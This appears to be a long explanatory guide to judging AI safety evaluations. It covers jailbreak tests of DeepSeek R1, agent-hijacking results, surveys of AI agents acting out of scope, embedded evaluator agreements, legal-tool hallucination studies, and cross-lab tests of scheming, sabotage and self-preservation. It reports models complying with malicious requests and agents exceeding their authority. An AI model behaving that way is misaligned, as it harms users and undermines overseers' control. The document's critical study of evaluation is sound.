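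In its press release, Enkrypt AI described R1 as 3 times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, 4 times more toxic than GPT-4o and 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. For each test, the company had picked the comparison with the largest multiple in the table. Each statement is roughly true, but comparing R1 only with GPT-4o would have given a much milder impression. TechRadar then generalised from one test against one model to chatbots in general with its headline *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*.

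Enkrypt AI did publish a sample prompt and answer for each test, so readers can judge what it counted as a failure. The press release mentions a "persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations". In the sample, Enkrypt AI asked R1 for a blog on the art of persuasion in terrorist recruitment. R1's answer, subtitled "Understanding and Countering the Tactics", describes how recruiters work and presents this as a way to resist them. The sample of insecure code is a short program that stays in memory after it finishes, an old technique used by both ordinary software and viruses. Five samples can't represent the whole test, but Enkrypt AI chose them itself and had little reason to pick weak ones.

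Both vendors sell protection against the problem they found. Cisco based its method on the one in its security product, AI Defense, and recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, which are filters that block harmful requests and answers. Enkrypt AI recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, and sells a platform that detects and removes threats from AI systems.

Cisco has an incentive to find weaknesses in any widely used model, from any country. In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang reported for Cisco on failures in leading closed models. They also warned that attack success rates from single prompts may be a poor basis for safety decisions, because the models ranked differently when they added attacks spanning several messages.

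### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, published its own results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. They judged R1-0528, an updated R1, to be DeepSeek's most secure model. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

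The government wanted a particular answer. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of models also helped produce that answer, because the four used for comparison did not include Llama 3.1, the American model that did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. The 8% therefore describes a few recent models from two companies, not American AI as a whole.

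CAISI has also published results that suit the government less well. In a later evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

The vendors' main finding, that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than the best American models, has held up well. Eight months later, CAISI found the same weakness when it compared an updated version with newer competitors. Businesses deciding in February 2025 whether to build on R1 could not have waited that long. Cisco's test cost less than $50, and because HarmBench is public, another team could run a similar one. An exact copy would require the attack program and the list of 50 prompts.

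The size of the gap between R1 and o1 is much less certain. Cisco's attacks succeeded against R1 100% of the time, about 4 times the rate for o1. R1 failed 45% of Enkrypt AI's tests for harmful content, 11 times the rate for o1.

### A claim from 2026

On 31 August 2026, Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents, released a survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reported the result the next day. The article names both companies, so the figure is easy to trace.

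According to TechInformed, the 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on their organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss, which they had caught before it did material harm. More than half of the headline figure is therefore near misses. These are worth knowing about, but a company with good controls may report more of them than a company that doesn't look for them.

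Cequence Security describes the sample as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that were "deploying or evaluating" AI agents. The sample therefore excludes smaller organisations and large ones that were doing neither. As with SailPoint, the sponsor gains if buyers worry about agents that exceed their authority.

Articles repeating the survey's figures contain two errors. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% as a share of the companies in the 65%, which would make it 19% of the sample. Khumalo (2026), in *Two Thirds of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, calls the survey "a tally of what they have already done". But 46% of respondents said they could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, so they would have struggled to make such a tally.

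Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, announced that 1.5 million agents in large British and American firms were "at risk of going rogue". This is an estimate, based on a survey of 750 technology executives, of how many agents nobody was monitoring or securing. It is not a count of agents that had done anything wrong. Gravitee also reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent, without giving separate figures for the two.

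## Judging whether an outside evaluator is independent

A lab can answer doubts about its own tests by letting outsiders check them. An outside evaluator did not build the model and, unlike a security vendor, usually has no product to sell against the faults it finds. But it may depend on the lab in other ways. Five questions uncover most of them, and a reader can often find the answers in the evaluator's report, its funding page and the lab's announcement:

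1. Who selected the evaluator?
2. Who pays it? Free computing power and free use of models count as well as fees.
3. Who grants access to models and records, and who can withdraw it?
4. Who can edit, delay or block the report?
5. Which past or future jobs link the two sides?

The first thing to check is how the lab selects its evaluators, because selection can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten groups test models for a lab, five of them strict and five lenient. Each year the lab renews its agreement with 90% of the lenient groups and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, an average of 3.6 lenient groups and 1.1 strict ones remain, so about 77% of the remaining evaluators are lenient, though none of them has changed a finding. The lab may not intend this, since its staff may just find the lenient groups easier to work with.

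### METR

The nonprofit METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The current arrangement therefore began with Anthropic choosing METR.

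The labs do not pay METR, which relies on donations from foundations and individuals and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It was once open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits, but now refuses any that employees of the leading labs make or direct. The labs do let it use their models for free, for its own research as well as for evaluations. For models already on sale, METR could raise money and pay the normal price instead. It can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a lab's internal records, so the third question matters more for METR than the second.

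EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has let six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them. A month before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

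Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR also competes with the labs for researchers, and the labs can pay more, so many of its staff could realistically take a job at a lab.

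These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. The narrower question of whether to believe METR's findings depends on whether METR can and does publish things Anthropic would rather not hear. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the company about how far its models had advanced. This is some evidence of independence, but the review also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and one disagreement can't show what an evaluator might leave unexamined because of close friendships or the prospect of a future job.

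### Accenture

Accenture is a for-profit consultancy that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

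Anthropic selected Accenture, controls its access and pays for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its own staff use, and it might also discourage clients from buying its advice on adopting AI.

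The direct payments are small relative to Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion a year. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of that revenue. But losing the contract would affect Faculty, which is leading the evaluation, much more than its parent company.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, saying in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources but that neither exists yet. It then said in its October announcement that evaluators need to be independent, which means holding no shares in the company they assess and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than Accenture does. Neither fully meets the operational part, because both need Anthropic's permission to do the work.

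### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November 2026: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo Research's terms.

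| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
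| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

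Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can tell readers about it. Apollo Research is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions made a meaningful difference. METR had a similar right in its November review of Anthropic. Readers should look for this statement before reading the findings. If an evaluator writes that its main conclusion rests on evidence it had to remove, readers have to trust its judgement, and the other questions about selection, money and jobs become more important.

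The rule on conversations could remove some of the most useful evidence. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. A report that mentions several refusals should therefore worry readers even if its conclusions are favourable.

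Transluce's agreement has a different gap. Its staff will examine at least one internal model, but the public will see results only for released models. Its public reports will therefore contain no evidence about the models that outsiders can't test themselves. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will see them.

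OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A lab may need time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it. But it may also replace a model within months, so a late report can reach customers after they have stopped using the version it describes. The time between the end of the evaluator's tests and publication shows how long readers waited.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had offered less than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.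 OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Publication terms can change quickly even between the same two organisations. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the review of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

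A lab's veto over an evaluator's reports can compromise the evaluator's independence even if the lab seems never to have used it. Readers see only the reports that were not vetoed, so to detect a veto they would have to know how many reviews the evaluator had started, as with the unpublished drug trials. An evaluator may also soften a draft because it knows the lab could block it. The October arrangement is therefore a real improvement, even though Anthropic had apparently not abused its earlier power.

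### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independence called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

AEF-1 disqualifies evaluators for some ties and requires them to disclose others. Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the company whose model is being tested. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

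Joe Bak-Coleman, a co-author of the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research, criticised the forum in two blog posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) concerns the forum's members and their funders. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises in detail.

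#### Past and future jobs

The word "simultaneously" leaves out anyone who has just left a lab or is about to join one. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate.
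- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The first example shows a fault in the checklist more than an attempt to hide something, since Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a broader test than AEF-1. It covers any conflict that would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published the full details. Job talks with the company under review would probably meet that test, whether or not they led to a job. Disclosing the talks gives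 readers more reason to trust the evaluation, but METR could have gone further and taken the person off the assessment.

Cunningham's case shows why a past job doesn't predict the direction of a bias. He left OpenAI in a dispute over whether its economists could publish unwelcome research. If the dispute affected his later work, it could have made him harsher towards OpenAI rather than kinder. The report should still have disclosed the job, so that readers could consider both possibilities.

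#### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not bar that company's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but would not be disqualified. Nothing published shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

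Goodfire has ties to OpenAI as well. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. In its announcement, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Anthropic's stake could give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, while the prospect of more work or a sale could give it a reason to be lenient. Readers can't assume these incentives cancel out, and should treat Goodfire's publications more like a supplier's reports than an auditor's.

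#### Donors and future access

Evaluators that refuse money from labs may accept it from people who own part of a lab. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. AEF-1 does not require the donors' stakes to be public. METR's rule against donations from lab employees doesn't cover investors. METR lists Schmidt Sciences among its supporters, and Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021.

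Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public would not accept oil investors funding the groups that inspect oil companies. This is a fair point about public trust but weaker evidence of bias, since the posts document connections but no altered findings. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome an alarming report about a company even if they own shares in it. Bak-Coleman also has a position in the argument. He has called the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" claim, and many of the groups in question take that danger seriously.

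The criticism about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator may worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. Transluce and OpenAI, for instance, intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but Transluce will be writing its first report while the details of the second are still unsettled. Disclosure can't remove this worry, because readers already know that every evaluator that works by invitation has it. A contract for several reports that the lab can't cancel would help, and so would a legal right of access.

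### Changing who chooses and who pays

Disclosing a tie leaves the tie in place. Several proposals would instead change who selects evaluators, who pays them or what gives them access.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The leading AI companies would pay into it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that some of them founded, would help start it. If five labs contributed equally, an evaluator that angered one of them would risk at most a fifth of the fund rather than its whole fee. But the labs share an interest in lenient evaluators, and an industry body might choose such evaluators. The central fund in the Gujarat experiment was one of four changes, so the experiment's success is not evidence that pooling the money would be enough.

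A government could also license private verifiers and require or encourage labs to hire one. Under some versions, a lab that passed would get some protection in lawsuits. Private firms may be able to pay for expertise more easily than a government department, and the threat of losing a licence would give them a reason to be careful. But labs would still choose among the licensed firms, so the lenient ones could attract the most business. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator could already withdraw an auditor's licence, yet false readings were common. A legal role could also keep discredited verifiers in business, as it may have done for rating agencies.

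Liability insurance would bring in a company that loses money if an assessment is too lenient. Because the insurer has to pay for the harm a model causes, it has good reason to find out how risky the model is before setting a price. This works best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to learn from past claims and small enough for them to pay. Catastrophes are too rare and too large for that, and Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that no single insurer may be able to cover one. Insurers also care only about harm that leads to a claim, and a chatbot that flatters millions of people might never produce one.

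Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test models without taking a fee from the lab, but their governments have interests of their own. Without a legal right of access, these bodies also need the lab's permission, just as private evaluators do. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to finish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. A reader should check whether the proposal would give evaluators any access that Anthropic could not withdraw.

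Another approach is to grade the audits. One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers distinguish a quick review from a deep investigation. But a high level would mainly describe how much the auditor could see, and the company might still have chosen and paid that auditor.

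All of these plans assume there is something definite to audit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company's accounts can be audited because accountants largely agree on what counts as revenue. Two equally independent AI evaluators could still reach opposite conclusions because they used different methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said in October that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that evaluators need expertise as well as access.

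Cotra's objection is strongest against reports that give only a pass or fail. It applies less to those that publish their evidence and reasoning, since other researchers can then dispute the method. Redaction matters here too, because readers can't assess a new method if the lab has removed the data behind it.

### What governments ask of auditors

According to Anthropic, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before those standards are ready.

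"Auditors or evaluators" is a broad phrase. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a six-week pilot whose staff OpenAI approves can count towards the same commitment as a much deeper inspection. Someone who reads that a lab has met the Accord's audit requirement still needs to ask all five questions about the auditor.

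The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under this requirement, a lab can't avoid scrutiny just by declining to invite an evaluator. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the risk of losing a yearly fee will give them the same leverage over auditors that bond issuers have over rating agencies.

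## Comparing answers from parties with different interests

Most evaluators have some tie to the companies they assess. But a reader can still learn a lot by comparing two imperfect sources that would gain from different answers.

Agreement between two parties counts for more when at least one of them would have gained by disagreeing. Suppose a chatbot's maker reports that the chatbot makes up a source in 8% of answers, and a competitor reports 12%. If they are biased, the maker's figure is probably too low and the competitor's too high, so the true rate probably lies between the two. Now suppose the maker reports 8% and a consultancy that installs the chatbot for clients reports 9%. These figures are closer together, but both companies gain from a low number, so the true rate could be 15%.

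Parties with opposed interests can still make the same mistakes. If the maker and the competitor use the same faulty questions or the same model grader, they may agree on a wrong answer.

### What makes a comparison fair

Two parties can also appear to disagree because they measured different things. Three conditions need checking before anyone blames the gap on bias:

1. **Same model version.** One tester may have used an early version, or the product before an update.
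2. **Same settings.** These include the tools and safeguards switched on, the computing budget and the number of attempts allowed.
3. **Same question.** The tasks should match, and so should the definition of a failure.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a model's score. Some hacking tests measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, while others measure whether it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance on each independent try would score 10% on the first measure and about 81% on the second.

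### Legal research tools

Lawyers have been punished for citing cases that a chatbot invented, so companies that sell legal AI have a strong reason to promise that their products don't invent cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, said that the method behind the company's Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the user's question.

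Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?*. The team, mostly from Stanford, had no competing product to sell, though academics can benefit from a striking result. They preregistered 202 questions in March 2024 to avoid picking ones that made the tools look bad. The questions ranged from bar exam problems to ones with a false assumption about the law. They scored the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals. Another grader, who had not seen the original scores, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

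| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a full answer, but in that column it looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

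#### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include the Westlaw tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to it, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and articles. Thomson Reuters objected, fairly, that this was the wrong tool for the questions, and then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. In the retest, Westlaw answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

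Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and suggested that the researchers had asked questions its customers rarely ask. The researchers marked incomplete answers strictly, but that can't explain the whole gap, because counting them all as accurate would raise Westlaw's score only from 42% to 67%. Unusual questions may explain some of the rest, although the tools did best on questions with a false assumption, which are probably the least typical, and worse on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice. Dahn's reply doesn't include the company's test questions, so outsiders can't repeat its tests.

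The two sides also used different definitions. When Dahn said "nearly zero", he was talking about made-up cases and statutes. Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found involved real cases and statutes. One Westlaw answer included the claim that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is legally impossible. Dahn's claim could therefore be true of invented cases even though a third of the answers contained some kind of error. Lawyers need to know about both kinds of error, and a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one.

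LexisNexis made an even narrower promise, only that a linked citation leads to a real document. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* reports that Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis also told LawSites that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the tests. That is a fair reason not to apply the 17% figure to the newer version, and a stronger reason not to apply it to products on sale in 2026.

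In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the study to advertise that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's Ask Practical Law AI. In the retest, the LexisNexis tool was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw, the closer equivalent.

#### Vendors that declined or withdrew

A second comparison came from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. In its first legal report, published in February 2025, it scored tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research. Vals AI moved legal research to a separate report.

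The three largest legal research platforms were missing from that report when it appeared in October. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Lexis+ AI therefore has no score in either report.

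The October report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers 200 questions that law firms helped to write. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Tools from three smaller companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. ChatGPT scored 80%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher for citing suitable sources.

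The lawyers' score fills a gap in the Stanford study, which didn't show how many mistakes people make on the same questions. ChatGPT's score is also informative because companies that sell specialist tools wouldn't have wanted a general chatbot to match them on accuracy. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer, but doesn't say which.

Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before publication, so its reports contain only scores that vendors were willing to have published. As with rating shopping, this can make the published average too high even if the scoring is fair. It is unclear whether vLex knew its results when it withdrew. The 78% to 81% scores therefore show how three willing companies performed, and may not represent legal AI in general. They can't be compared with the Stanford figures to measure progress, because the products, questions and scoring all differ.

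### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models that summer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab used its own tests, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The labs looked for behaviour such as flattery, sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

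Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had mixed results. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially in cooperating with harmful requests. Some of these OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

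OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following the instruction hierarchy, the rules for which instructions take priority when they conflict. It also tested for scheming. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had both the highest and the lowest rates, and that the average was below 25%. As in the blackmail study, the scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

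A company's findings are most credible when they favour a competitor. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's own largest model. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 matches its commercial interests, so its definition of cooperation with misuse deserves closer scrutiny.

Both labs also concluded that none of the models was severely misaligned, meaning that none consistently worked against what its developers and users wanted. The labs' interests largely coincide here, because both sell AI models and would suffer if the public came to think that leading models were dangerous. Both also knew that they were about to publish results on each other's models, which could have discouraged harsh language. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and agreement from a third party with no models to sell would have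 been more informative.

The exchange could not show which lab's models were safer overall. Each lab had designed its tests while developing its own models, and may already have fixed the problems those tests were good at finding, an advantage a rival's model would not have had. Switching off safeguards helps researchers see how a model itself behaves, but customers use the model with its safeguards on. The comparison also soon became dated, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Anthropic's researchers described the science of such evaluations as "new and far from mature".

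### METR reviews a reassuring risk report

A lab's conclusion can be right even if its evidence is poor. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up AI development or weapons research so much that people couldn't respond in time.

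The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, which takes no payment from the labs, published its assessment in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey's wording as well as its results.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so even if all 16 respondents had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

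Five of the 16 participants did not choose "below 50%" at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "below 50%" and one missing answer. METR described Anthropic's error as miscounting a missing response as a negative one.

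METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question and nobody asked them. The survey's introduction said that staff's answers would help decide whether the model needed a stricter safety classification, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both could have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

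METR also disputed a step in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but a model could greatly speed up progress without it. For example, AI could run all the experiments while people chose what to investigate.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model largely automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

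This agreement is stronger evidence than a second opinion on the same survey would be, because METR's main reasons did not depend on the survey. But some of those reasons became available only after the release, so readers had much less reason to accept the conclusion when Anthropic published its report in February than they did in May. The review also doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

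Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR expected the company to correct the survey result and released a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was alarming. The company described a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Sceptics suspected that the claims were exaggerated.

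Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit known weaknesses. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This supports Anthropic's claim, though the index is not fully independent of the labs, because some scores came from their own publications and one of the benchmarks behind the jump above the trend was Anthropic's.

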